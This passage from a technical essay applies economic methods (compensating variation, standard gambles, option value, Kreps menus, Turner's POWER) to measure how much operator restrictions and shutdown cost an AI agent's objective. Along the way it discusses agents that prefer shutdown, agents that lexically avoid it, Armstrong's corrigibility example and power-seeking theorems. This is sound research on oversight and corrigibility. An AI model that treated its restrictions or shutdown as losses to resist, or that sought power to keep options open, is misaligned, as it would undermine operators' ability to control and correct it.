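In the call-budget example, suppose the cap is 2 calls and the operator starts requiring a confirmation call for every job, so each job takes 2 calls. The agent can then do only the job worth 6, and its attainable value falls from 9 to 6. It would need 4 calls to get back to 9, so the compensating variation is 2 calls. Without the confirmation rule, a cap of 1 call would also leave it with 6, so the equivalent variation is 1 call. Rescaling the utilities changes neither figure, but the two differ by a factor of two.

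In surveys, people also ask for much more to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it. *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys* (Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith, 2016) reports that most economists now explain this by the finding that people mind losses more than they value equal gains. The agent above has no such bias, and its two figures differ because calls are worth less to it under the confirmation rule. In 1993 a US government panel recommended asking only what people would pay, as the "conservative choice", but Whittington and colleagues object that a lower figure may be too low.

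Sometimes no number of extra calls can compensate an agent for a restriction. If the operator forbids the job worth 6, the other two jobs are worth 4 in total, so an agent that used to achieve 9 cannot get back there. The equivalent variation still exists. With a cap of 2 calls, the restriction reduces the agent's value from 9 to 4. The unrestricted agent would achieve 4 with a cap of two-thirds of a call on average, so the loss is equivalent to lowering the cap by 1⅓ calls.

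Health economists use time in the same way. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, respondents compared ten years in poor health with a shorter period in full health. Someone who found seven years in full health just as good gave the condition a value of 0.7. We can do the same for an agent that picks a project at every step and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It can achieve 100 without a restriction and 90 with A permanently blocked. It would also achieve about 90 if it ran unrestricted for 22 steps and was then switched off.

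When an agent is built on a language model, researchers have to estimate these exchange rates from its choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or saving an OpenAI model's weights from deletion. Abels and colleagues estimated rates from games about shared resources. A model with an environmental rate of two is indifferent between keeping two tokens (the games' currency) and providing one unit of environmental benefit. Abels and colleagues also show why even inconsistent choices cannot determine the overall scale of a model's utilities. Doubling every utility and halving the parameter for how reliably the model picks the best option leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

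These exchange rates may not be stable enough to serve as a unit. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The median exchange rate shifted by a factor of 2.47 between contexts. The choices involved outcomes such as lives in different regions, so rates for tool calls could be steadier. If they aren't, a restriction equivalent to two calls in one task could be equivalent to about five in another.

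### The standard gamble

The last row of the table has a direct interpretation as a probability. Suppose the agent can either accept a restriction or take a gamble in which the operator switches it off with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it unrestricted. Let *U* be the agent's attainable value without the restriction, *R* its attainable value with it, and *O* the value of being off. The agent is indifferent when

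$$R = (1 - p)\,U + p\,O \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{U - R}{U - O}$$

For restriction X, *p* = (10 − 9)/(10 − 0) = 0.1, so X is exactly as bad for the agent's objective as a 10% chance of shutdown. Blocking C and D gives 0, blocking A and B gives 0.6, and blocking everything gives 1. In the call-budget example, lowering the cap from 3 calls to 2 also gives 0.1, and lowering it to 1 gives 0.4.

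This unit suits partial restrictions because it places them between leaving the agent alone and switching it off, both of which every operator can already do. It works equally well for blocked actions, caps and approval rules. Neither a terrible project that the agent would never choose nor the choice of zero point affects it.

The method comes from health economics, where the bad outcome is death. For *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) surveyed 302 members of the UK public. In one question, respondents chose between ten years with a brain tumour condition that caused one mild seizure a year and a gamble that would lead to either ten years of perfect health or death within a week. The condition's average value was 0.504, equivalent to accepting roughly a 50% risk of death to avoid it. The description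 also mentioned effects such as worry and social isolation, but such a high accepted risk still raises doubts about how well people can answer these questions.

Robinson and colleagues expected biased answers if they compared a one-day seizure directly with death, so they used a *chained* gamble, which compares the small harm with a moderately bad condition and then that condition with death. For restrictions, the intermediate outcome can be the block on both A and B, which leaves the agent with 4. X is as bad as a 1/6 chance of that block, since (10 − 9)/(10 − 4) = 1/6, and the block is as bad as a 0.6 chance of shutdown. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.1 again. The direct and chained methods always agree for an agent that maximises expected utility, so a disagreement would be evidence that the agent's answers don't come from a single utility function. Chaining also helps with very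 small losses. The survey varied the risk in steps of 10%, which is too coarse for an approval rule with a refusal rate of 3%, where *p* is 0.003.

### When shutdown is not the worst outcome

The gamble depends on how bad shutdown is for the agent's objective, and that can change while the restriction stays the same. Suppose another agent would take over after a shutdown and achieve 8. Then *O* = 8 and X has a *p* of 0.5, although the loss is still 1. An operator who compares figures over time could mistake a better replacement for a harsher restriction.

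If the replacement would achieve 9.5, the formula gives *p* = 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so no gamble matches the restriction, and the agent would rather be off than work under X. If being off is worth exactly 10, the formula divides by zero. If it is worth 12, the result is −0.5, which isn't a valid probability either. Agents like this are possible in theory. In the theorem that Thorstad discusses, an agent that prefers what follows when the button is pressed will reliably press it.

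Health economists have the same problem with conditions that people consider worse than death. The Canadian survey used a separate question for these, with raw answers that could go as low as −39, and then rescaled the answers so that none fell below −0.975. *The QALY is ableist* calls the usual lower limit of −1 rather arbitrary, though without a limit a few extreme answers can dominate the average. For AI agents, it seems better to report *U*, *R* and *O* together on one scale and state that the agent prefers shutdown to the restriction.

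The gamble can also fail because of the structure of the agent's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers lexicographic utilities, where one consideration always takes priority and the rest only break ties. If an agent's first priority were avoiding shutdown, it would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of shutdown to escape any restriction that left it running. Every such restriction would get a *p* of 0, however severe. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no single point of indifference, in which case we can report at best a range of probabilities.

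### Comparing losses between agents

An operator with several agents may want to know which loses most from a restriction. Economists have argued about how to make such comparisons between people since at least the 1930s. *Expected utility* (Quiggin 2002) recounts that they had just rebuilt their theory on preferences alone when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern reintroduced numerical utilities for choices under risk. But each person's utilities are derived from that person's preferences alone, so they don't by themselves show who loses more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares treating Alice's 10 as equal to Bob's 10 with treating an A in differential equations as equal to an A in basket weaving.

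A common remedy is to use a fixed rule to put everyone's utilities on the same scale. The *zero-one rule* gives each person's worst option a 0 and best option a 1. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* defends adding up utilities rescaled this way, and derives the method from axioms of fairness and consistency. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting the worst option to 0 and the sum of all the options' values to 1.

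In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord address this challenge mainly for someone unsure which moral theory is right, though they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. They want theories that the person finds equally likely to have "equal say". Suppose Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If the two theories are scaled to the same range, a lie is as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer even to save her family.

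They prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how far a theory's values spread around their average. Their main argument is geometric. A theory that assigns every option the same value has no influence on the decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They acknowledge that distance can be measured in other ways, one of which results in equalising the ranges instead.

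The choice of rule can decide the answer. Suppose a second agent has ten projects, of which one is worth 20, eight are worth 18 and one is worth 0. Being off is also worth 0 to it. If its best project is blocked, it loses 2.

| Loss from blocking the best project | First agent | Second agent | Who loses more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of range | 11% | 10% | First |
| Standard deviations | 0.27 | 0.36 | Second |
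| Standard gamble | 0.10 | 0.10 | Equal |

More facts about the agents' choices would not settle which row is right. Using the standard gamble to compare agents assumes that shutdown is equally bad for all of them, which is a judgement about how much each agent's objective should count. An operator might reasonably adopt this assumption as a fair rule for sharing out a limited budget, but the result would not show which agent really loses more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate these two uses, and disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say tells us anything about how they actually compare. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal comparisons of the good*, is more hopeful about comparing people, and treats the obstacle as a lack of knowledge rather than an impossibility.

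Rescaling separately for each decision can also produce cycles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any statistical rule used this way can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. They therefore prefer to fix the scale across all the decisions someone might face, although this is much harder in practice and requires a probability for each possible set of options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another researcher who worked with them on the problem, reports that the search for a clearly best rule in a sense failed. It adds that if a rule never picks an outcome when another would be better for everyone, and doesn't let one party decide, somebody can sometimes gain by lying about their utilities.

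## What is lost when an option the agent was not going to use is removed?

In the project example, blocking C and D (restriction Y) does not lower the agent's expected value as long as it is sure that A will be worth 10. If A might fail, C is the agent's fallback, and blocking C lowers the expected value even if the agent never ends up needing it.

Suppose projects A and B are both worthless with probability *p*, and the agent learns whether they are before it chooses. An unrestricted agent picks A if A is good and C otherwise, for an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. Restriction X, which blocks A, reduces this to 9(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. Restriction Y reduces it to 10(1 − *p*), because the agent has no fallback when A and B are worthless. So X lowers the expected value by 1 − *p*, and Y lowers it by 4*p*.

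| *p* | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Y if the agent learns nothing before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2 |

The two restrictions cause the same loss of attainable utility at *p* = 0.2, and Y causes a larger loss when *p* is higher. The measure is unchanged, but the agent's policies now include "pick A unless it fails, and then pick C", which Y rules out.

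The loss also depends on which projects fail together. If A and B each fail with probability 0.3, independently, B can stand in for A, and the agent needs C only the 9% of the time when both fail. The agent then loses 0.36 under Y and 1.75 under X, because X leaves it with only one good project, which might fail, instead of two. The ranking therefore flips back, although each project is as likely to fail as before.

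### Parks and forests

Economists first studied this problem in nature conservation. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, considered a privately owned park with something unique in it, such as Sequoia National Park. Some people would pay to keep the chance of visiting one day, but the owner can charge only those who come. The park might therefore close for lack of profit even though it is worth keeping, and Weisbrod argued that a subsidy can then make sense.

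Later economists defined option value in this setting as the most someone would pay in advance minus the benefit they can expect on average. It depends on the person's attitude to risk, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that it can be negative.

A different version is more useful for restrictions, because it is never negative and does not require risk aversion. It comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from a French economist working separately, Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Someone has to decide whether to develop a piece of land. Development is irreversible, and the benefits of preserving the land are uncertain now but will become clearer later. Preserving it for the time being therefore has an extra benefit, which Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*:

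$$\text{QOV} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a} u(a,\theta)\right] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,\theta)\right]$$

Here *a* is the later choice, θ is the information that arrives before it, and *u* is the resulting benefit. The first term is the expected benefit of choosing after learning θ, and the second is the expected benefit of choosing based on averages. The difference can't be negative, because someone who has information can always ignore it.

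In the OECD's example, a planner has left a forest standing for now. Preserving it permanently will bring a total benefit of 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while developing it later will bring 140. If both outcomes are equally likely, a planner who learns which is true before choosing gets 230 on average. A planner who has to choose using the averages preserves the forest and gets 190. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had used the averages.

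### Deadlines and delays

Business investments raise the same problem. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that firms can't recover most of their investment spending but can often delay it until they know more. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared such an investment to a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. They count losing the chance to wait for news as part of the cost of investing today. They define option value as the value of being able to invest now or later, minus the value of having to invest now or never.

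Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was equivalent to quasi-option value. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) builds on an earlier correction by other economists to show that the two can differ. Quasi-option value compares learning with not learning, assuming the agent waits, whereas Dixit and Pindyck compare being allowed to wait with not being allowed to.

In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal probability. An agent that waits one period learns the payoff but must discount both the cost and the payoff by γ. The last two rows of the table apply this example to a deadline, which forces the agent to start now or never, and to a compulsory delay, such as an approval that takes one period.

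| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of starting now | 1 | 1 |
| Value of waiting, learning and then deciding | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Cost of a deadline (Dixit and Pindyck's option value) | 0.35 | 0 |
| Cost of a compulsory delay | 0 | 0.1 |

The patient agent would have waited anyway, so only the deadline makes it worse off, while the impatient agent would have started at once, so only the delay does. The agent's preference switches at γ = 2/3, where starting now and waiting are equally good. An operator choosing between the two rules would need to know how quickly the agent discounts future rewards, and could easily pick the one that leaves it worse off by mistake.

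Quasi-option value is positive in both columns, even though the impatient agent would never wait to benefit from it. Dixit and Pindyck's comparison is therefore the better model for measuring restrictions. It changes what the agent may do but not what the agent will learn.

### Why the agent has to learn something first

At *p* = 0.3, project A is worth 7 on average and C is worth 4. An agent that learns nothing before choosing will always pick A, so it loses nothing when C and D are removed. The whole loss of 1.2 comes from no longer being able to switch after bad news. The OECD makes this point about delay, saying there is nothing to gain from waiting if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

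At *p* = 0.8, A is worth only 2 on average, so the agent would pick C even without any news. Y then lowers the agent's expected payoff by 2 if the agent learns nothing and by 3.2 if it learns in time. In Traeger's terms, the 2 is *simple option value*, which an option has even when no information is coming, and the other 1.2 is quasi-option value, which vanishes without learning. An option with simple option value is one the agent was already planning to use, so a true fallback has only quasi-option value.

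Real agents will often get partial information. Suppose a warning reaches the agent before it commits itself in a fraction *q* of the cases where A and B fail, and there are no false alarms. Y then costs 4*pq*. At *p* = 0.3, this exceeds the cost of X only if *q* is at least 58%.

The news also has to be bad enough to change the agent's choice. If the bad outcome only halved the values of A and B, to 5 and 4.5, the agent would still pick A and would lose nothing if C and D were removed, however well informed it was. An operator who can wait for the same news can sometimes avoid the loss entirely by removing C and D only once it is clear that A is good.

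There is little evidence about how large these values are in practice, and it comes from environmental economics. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger effect in a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation people implicitly wanted for deciding immediately, instead of taking another year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The sample was small and the two studies measured different things, but it would be unwise to assume that the value of a fallback is always minor.

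### What an agent's choice of menu reveals

The agent's loss from Y depends on how likely A is to fail and on what C is worth if it does. We can't learn either from seeing the agent pick A. In 1979 the economist David Kreps showed how much we can learn when an agent first picks a menu and later picks an option from it. An agent that prefers the menu {A, C} to the menu {A} must think it might want C.

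Kreps assumed a finite number of options and imposed three conditions on how the agent ranks menus:

- *Ordering:* the agent can compare any two menus, and its comparisons are consistent. If it likes the first at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- *Preference for flexibility:* a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
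- *Redundancy carries over:* if adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger version of that menu doesn't improve it either. For example, if D adds nothing to {C}, it adds nothing to {A, C}.

He proved that an agent meets these conditions if and only if we can describe its ranking with a formula of this kind:

$$V(M) = \sum_{s} \pi(s)\, \max_{a \in M} u(a,s)$$

*M* is a menu, each *s* is a possible future taste, π(*s*) is its probability, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good option *a* is under that taste. The agent ranks menus as though it will learn its taste and then pick the best option available. The project example has the same structure, with two "tastes", one under which A is best and one under which C is best. If there is only one possible taste, a menu is as good as its best option, and the agent loses nothing from Y.

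Restriction X leaves the agent with the menu {B, C, D}, and restriction Y leaves it with {A, B}. At *p* = 0.3 the first menu is worth 7.5 and the second 7, so Y is the worse restriction and the agent should choose to work under X.

The ranking doesn't show how much worse Y is, though. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that models in this tradition also can't separate the agent's beliefs (probabilities) from its tastes (utilities). Suppose one agent has a 30% chance of needing a fallback worth 4, and another has a 10% chance of needing one worth 12. Both fallbacks contribute 1.2 to the formula, and if we rescale the other values to match, the two agents rank every menu identically. An operator therefore can't use the ranking to find out whether the agent expects project A to fail.

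More data can fill some of these gaps. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) let menus include lotteries and show that the set of possible future tastes is then essentially unique. One version of their model drops the second condition, so an agent may sometimes prefer a smaller menu in order to commit itself. Ahn and Sarver add data on what the agent later picks from its menu. If the agent anticipates its own choices correctly, these data determine both the probabilities and the sizes of the utilities. They also identify when an agent has overlooked a taste it later turns out to have. An agent that has overlooked the possibility of A failing would treat *p* as 0 and see no cost in Y.

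Even with all this data, we get a model in which the agent behaves *as if* it had certain beliefs. The model would fit equally well if the agent had learned by trial and error to keep its options open.

### Flexibility for its own sake

The simplest way to measure flexibility is to count options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting is the only rule that meets three plausible-looking conditions: all menus with a single option offer equal freedom, two options offer more freedom than either one alone, and adding the same new option to two menus never changes which offers more. By this measure, Y always removes twice as much freedom as X, whatever the projects are worth. Pattanaik and Xu call the rule "naive". Amartya Sen objected to the first condition, arguing that someone who may only hop home on one leg does not have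 as much freedom as someone who may only walk. Counting also ignores how different the options are. Two near-identical projects that fail together count as much as two that fail independently, though the second pair is a far better safeguard.

We might hope to do better by measuring how much difference an agent's later choices can make. In *Corrigibility thoughts I*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong shows how this can go badly wrong. Armstrong imagines an AI that maximises paperclips, whose operators will almost certainly change it to maximise staples. It can buy shares in a paperclip company or a staple company, and has four options:

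| Option | Paperclip value | Staple value |
|---|---|---|
| A: buy paperclip shares and never trade again | 100 | 0 |
| B: buy paperclip shares but keep the ability to switch | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| C: get slightly more paperclip shares by destroying the staple company and most of the world | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D: a flexible version of C | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

Where the table gives two values, the AI can choose later which pair it wants. After its goal changes to staples, switching gains it 100 under B and 1,000 under D. D therefore leaves the AI with the most influence over the outcome, but every outcome it can still reach is terrible for staples. If the goal is likely to change this way, D has very low expected utility.

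Kreps's formula doesn't have this problem. His conditions require the agent to prefer a menu to any smaller menu contained in it, but D doesn't contain B's outcomes, so they don't favour D. If staples are among the possible future tastes, the formula gives D a very low value. The problem comes from treating flexibility as a goal in itself, separately from how good the options are.

Armstrong concludes that an AI must give staples at least a little weight from the beginning if it is to avoid options like D. With a weight of *w* on staples and 1 − *w* on paperclips, B is worth 100 and D is worth 101(1 − *w*) − 999,000*w*, so B is better once *w* exceeds about one in a million. If *w* is zero, the AI prefers D because it provides one more unit of paperclip value.

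## How does POWER rate a restriction?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Because their measure, POWER, averages over many objectives, an operator can use it without knowing the agent's objective. In the project example, restriction Y, which blocks C and D, reduces POWER more than restriction X, which blocks A. This reverses their ranking by attainable-utility loss.

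### From visits to an average

Each policy leads the agent to spend its time in different states. A *visit distribution* records this as a list with one entry per state, where a visit *t* steps from now counts as γ^*t*:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step *t* and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in one state forever has an entry of 10 for that state. If it alternates between two states, the entries are about 5.3 for the one it starts in and 4.7 for the other.

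Turner and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state. A policy's value is then each state's reward times the discounted number of visits to it, summed over all states. The attainable value $V^*_R(s)$ for a reward function *R* is the highest such sum among the available visit distributions, and a restriction removes some of those distributions.

We then choose a probability distribution 𝒟 over reward functions and average $V^*_R(s)$ over it. A common choice draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. As in Kreps's formula for menus, the maximum is inside the average, so the average uses the best policy for each reward function.

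This average has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't influence, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the current reward and rescale:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

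After the subtraction, the remaining visits add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total reward into an average per visit.

The table applies this to three states from their main example, with uniform rewards. The first is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. In the second, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must come straight back. In the third, it can also stay in the neighbouring state.

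| State | Average value, γ = 0.9 | Average value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 5 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neighbour for visits only | 5.8 | 58.3 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Two lasting options | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single uniform draw. With two lasting options, the agent can choose the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two uniform draws. For *n* draws, the expected maximum is *n*/(*n* + 1).

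An agent in the third state could also alternate between the two states forever, but that is never better than staying in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution *dominated*. A rule against alternating would not reduce the maximum reward the agent could get, whatever its objective.

### The project example

To fit the project example into this model, suppose each project leads to its own state, where the agent stays and collects that state's reward at every step. We ignore the actual values of 10, 9, 4 and 1 and instead draw the four rewards from a uniform distribution.

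| Situation | Projects left | POWER | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4 | 4/5 | 0 |
| X (A blocked) | 3 | 3/4 | 0.05 |
| Y (C and D blocked) | 2 | 2/3 | 0.133 |
| A, B and C blocked | 1 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| Agent switched off | 0 | 1/2 | 0.3 |

The current reward is the same with and without a restriction, so it cancels when we compare them. What remains is the average attainable-utility loss over all the objectives, in rescaled units:

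$$\text{POWER loss} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\text{loss}_R(s)\right]$$

A is the best project for a quarter of random objectives. Under X, these objectives lose 0.2 on average because the agent has to fall back on the second-best project. The other three quarters lose nothing, so the average loss across all objectives is 0.05. Y affects half of the objectives, and those lose about 0.27 on average.

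Averaging this way assumes that we can compare losses between objectives, since multiplying one objective's rewards by 100 would make its loss count 100 times as much.

In the last row of the table, the loss from switching the agent off is no greater than the loss from leaving it with a single project. This is because the model treats being off as another state, to which a random objective assigns an average reward of 1/2. If we instead fixed the reward for being off at 0 for every objective, as in the original project example, the loss from shutdown would be 0.8.

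### More options mean more POWER, for most distributions

A restriction that only removes policies can't raise attainable value for any objective, so it can't raise POWER either, whichever distribution we choose.

Comparing X with Y is harder. X leaves the menu {B, C, D} and Y leaves {A, B}, so neither menu contains the other. Turner and colleagues handle such cases with a symmetry argument. If we swap the labels A and C, Y's menu becomes {C, B}, which is part of X's menu, so X's menu contains a *copy* of Y's.

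The agent's actual values, 10, 9, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four projects in 24 ways. Y's menu is better in the 6 assignments where A is worth 10. In each of these, swapping the values of A and C makes C worth 10, so X's menu becomes better. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so X's menu must be better at least as often as Y's. It is better in 12 assignments, and the menus tie in the 6 where B is worth 10.

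The general theorem applies the same pairing to whole sets of visit distributions. If the set available from state *s* contains a copy of all the non-dominated visit distributions available from *s*′, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s*′ for *most* distributions over reward functions. The copy must come from swapping pairs of states and leaving the others unchanged.

"Most" has a narrow meaning here. Turner and colleagues take any distribution over reward functions and shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way. They call the resulting set of distributions an *orbit*. The theorem guarantees that in every orbit, at least as many distributions give *s* strictly more POWER as give it strictly less. Each distribution counts once, though they acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others. In our example, 6 of the 24 assignments favour Y's menu,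 and the agent's objective is one of those 6.

If the distribution treats all states alike, as independent uniform draws do, shuffling doesn't change it. Its orbit then has only one member, so the inequality holds outright. This is why X ranks above Y in the table without qualification.

Another result bounds how much a reversible change can affect POWER. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. For example, suppose the agent can disable one of its tools and re-enable it a step later. Disabling the tool lowers POWER by at most 0.1 when γ = 0.9, and by at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99. The bound doesn't cover a tool that only the operator can restore, because the agent can't be certain it will return to the state where the tool works.

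*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) represents an agent's options as the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. A restriction that shrinks this set in every direction makes every agent worse off, unless the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes. Suppose the operator lets the agent choose a project but replaces the choice with a random one 10% of the time. The agent in our example can then expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, a loss of 0.4. POWER falls by 0.03, which is less than under X, even though X would leave three quarters of random objectives unaffected.

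### How the choice of distribution matters

POWER loss is a poor estimate of how much a restriction hurts a particular agent's objective. Blocking D lowers POWER by 0.05, the same as blocking A, even though our agent would never pick D. To account for its preferences, we have to put them into the distribution.

If the distribution contains only the agent's own objective, POWER loss equals the attainable-utility loss, apart from the rescaling. Turner and colleagues point out that even a terminal state has the maximum possible POWER under a distribution in which the agent wants only to be in that state.

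In intermediate cases, the operator has partial knowledge of the agent. Suppose the operator assigns probability *w* to the project values being 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 (the original values divided by ten), and otherwise assumes uniform draws. The loss from X is then 0.1*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*), and the loss from Y is 0.133(1 − *w*). X causes the larger loss once *w* exceeds 5/11, or about 45%.

Assuming complete ignorance about which outcomes an agent prefers still doesn't settle the ranking. Tarsney describes "easy to please" agents, for which nearly every outcome is good, and "hard to please" agents, for which nearly every outcome is bad. To adapt an example from his proof to our four projects, we can suppose that under one restriction the agent vetoes a project and gets one of the other three at random. Under the other, it picks a favourite, which it gets with probability 1/2, and it gets each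 of the remaining three with probability 1/6.

| Objective | Veto one project | Favour one project |
|---|---|---|
| Three projects worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One project worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Four independent uniform draws | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An easy-to-please agent mainly wants to avoid the bad project, while a hard-to-please one wants the best chance of getting the good project. With uniform draws, the two restrictions happen to tie. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict which situation an agent with unknown goals will choose. To fill the gaps in the ranking, we need to know something about how agents get their goals.

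### What counts as a state?

The result also depends on how finely we describe the world. In the call-budget example, suppose we describe the final outcome by which of the three jobs are done, and the agent may leave any of them undone. With a cap of 3 calls, it can produce eight sets of finished jobs, including the empty set. With caps of 2, 1 and 0, it can produce seven, four and one. If we draw a separate uniform reward for each set, POWER is 8/9, 7/8, 4/5 and 1/2. Lowering the cap from 3 to 2 then accounts for only 4% of the total drop from a cap of 3 to a cap of 0.

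We could instead draw one reward per job and add up the rewards of the jobs the agent finishes. This matches the structure of the task, but rewards are no longer drawn separately for each state. The average attainable value is 1.5, 1.25, 0.75 and 0 for caps of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and lowering the cap from 3 to 2 now accounts for 17% of the total drop. Neither calculation uses the jobs' actual values of 6, 3 and 1.

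Thorstad (2026) raises a related objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose an agent can enter Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that it can never leave. Each state amounts to counting a different sheep. With enough of these states, the theorems imply that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. A sensible agent would presumably treat the states as much the same. Thorstad argues that, in that case, we also can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

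The objection matters for anyone who uses POWER to limit restrictions. An operator could block projects A and B and add ten others that are each worth 0 to the agent. With twelve options, the agent's POWER would rise from 0.8 to 0.92, while the most value it can attain would fall from 10 to 4. A realistic reward distribution would remove most of this effect by giving near-identical states near-identical rewards. However, someone would have to decide which states are alike.

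Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a given agent from shuffled objectives. We can write down the opposite values for someone who would help an old lady cross the street and would hate to rob her, but that doesn't mean the person came close to having them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard. POWER is easier to justify when one restriction applies to many agents with different objectives. It then estimates their average loss, provided the distribution of objectives it uses resembles the agents' own.

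### Average size and frequency

A move that leads to greater POWER can still be suboptimal for most objectives. Turner and colleagues give an example in the limit as γ approaches 1. One move leads to a state with access to three lasting options, and another leads directly to a state with access to only two of those three. With uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the best of the three options is one of the shared pair with probability 2/3, and reaching that pair through the first state takes longer. The second move is therefore optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3.

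POWER depends on the mean attainable value, whereas the probability of being optimal behaves more like a median. A restriction can therefore cause a large POWER loss by greatly reducing the attainable value for a few objectives or by slightly reducing it for many. An operator who wants to know how many agents a restriction would affect needs the probability of being optimal as well as POWER.

### Agents that miss some of their options

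POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every objective. Under some policy you buy the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues note that it would be strange to say you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy with the policy the agent would actually use for each objective.

The paper's example is an agent with an astronomical number of actions. Half of its first actions lead left, where it can easily reach either of two final states. The other half lead right, where one action leads to a second final state, another leads to a third, and all the rest lead to the first. With uniform rewards, an ideal agent has a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that hasn't discovered the two rare actions can reach only one final state on the right, so it has more POWER on the left. The agent's POWER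 at the start is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

This can also reverse the ranking of restrictions. Suppose the agent in the project example doesn't know that C and D exist. Its POWER without a restriction is 2/3. Y doesn't change that, but X leaves it with only B and lowers its POWER by 1/6. To rank the restrictions, an operator would need to know what the agent has discovered, and the ranking could change as the agent learns.

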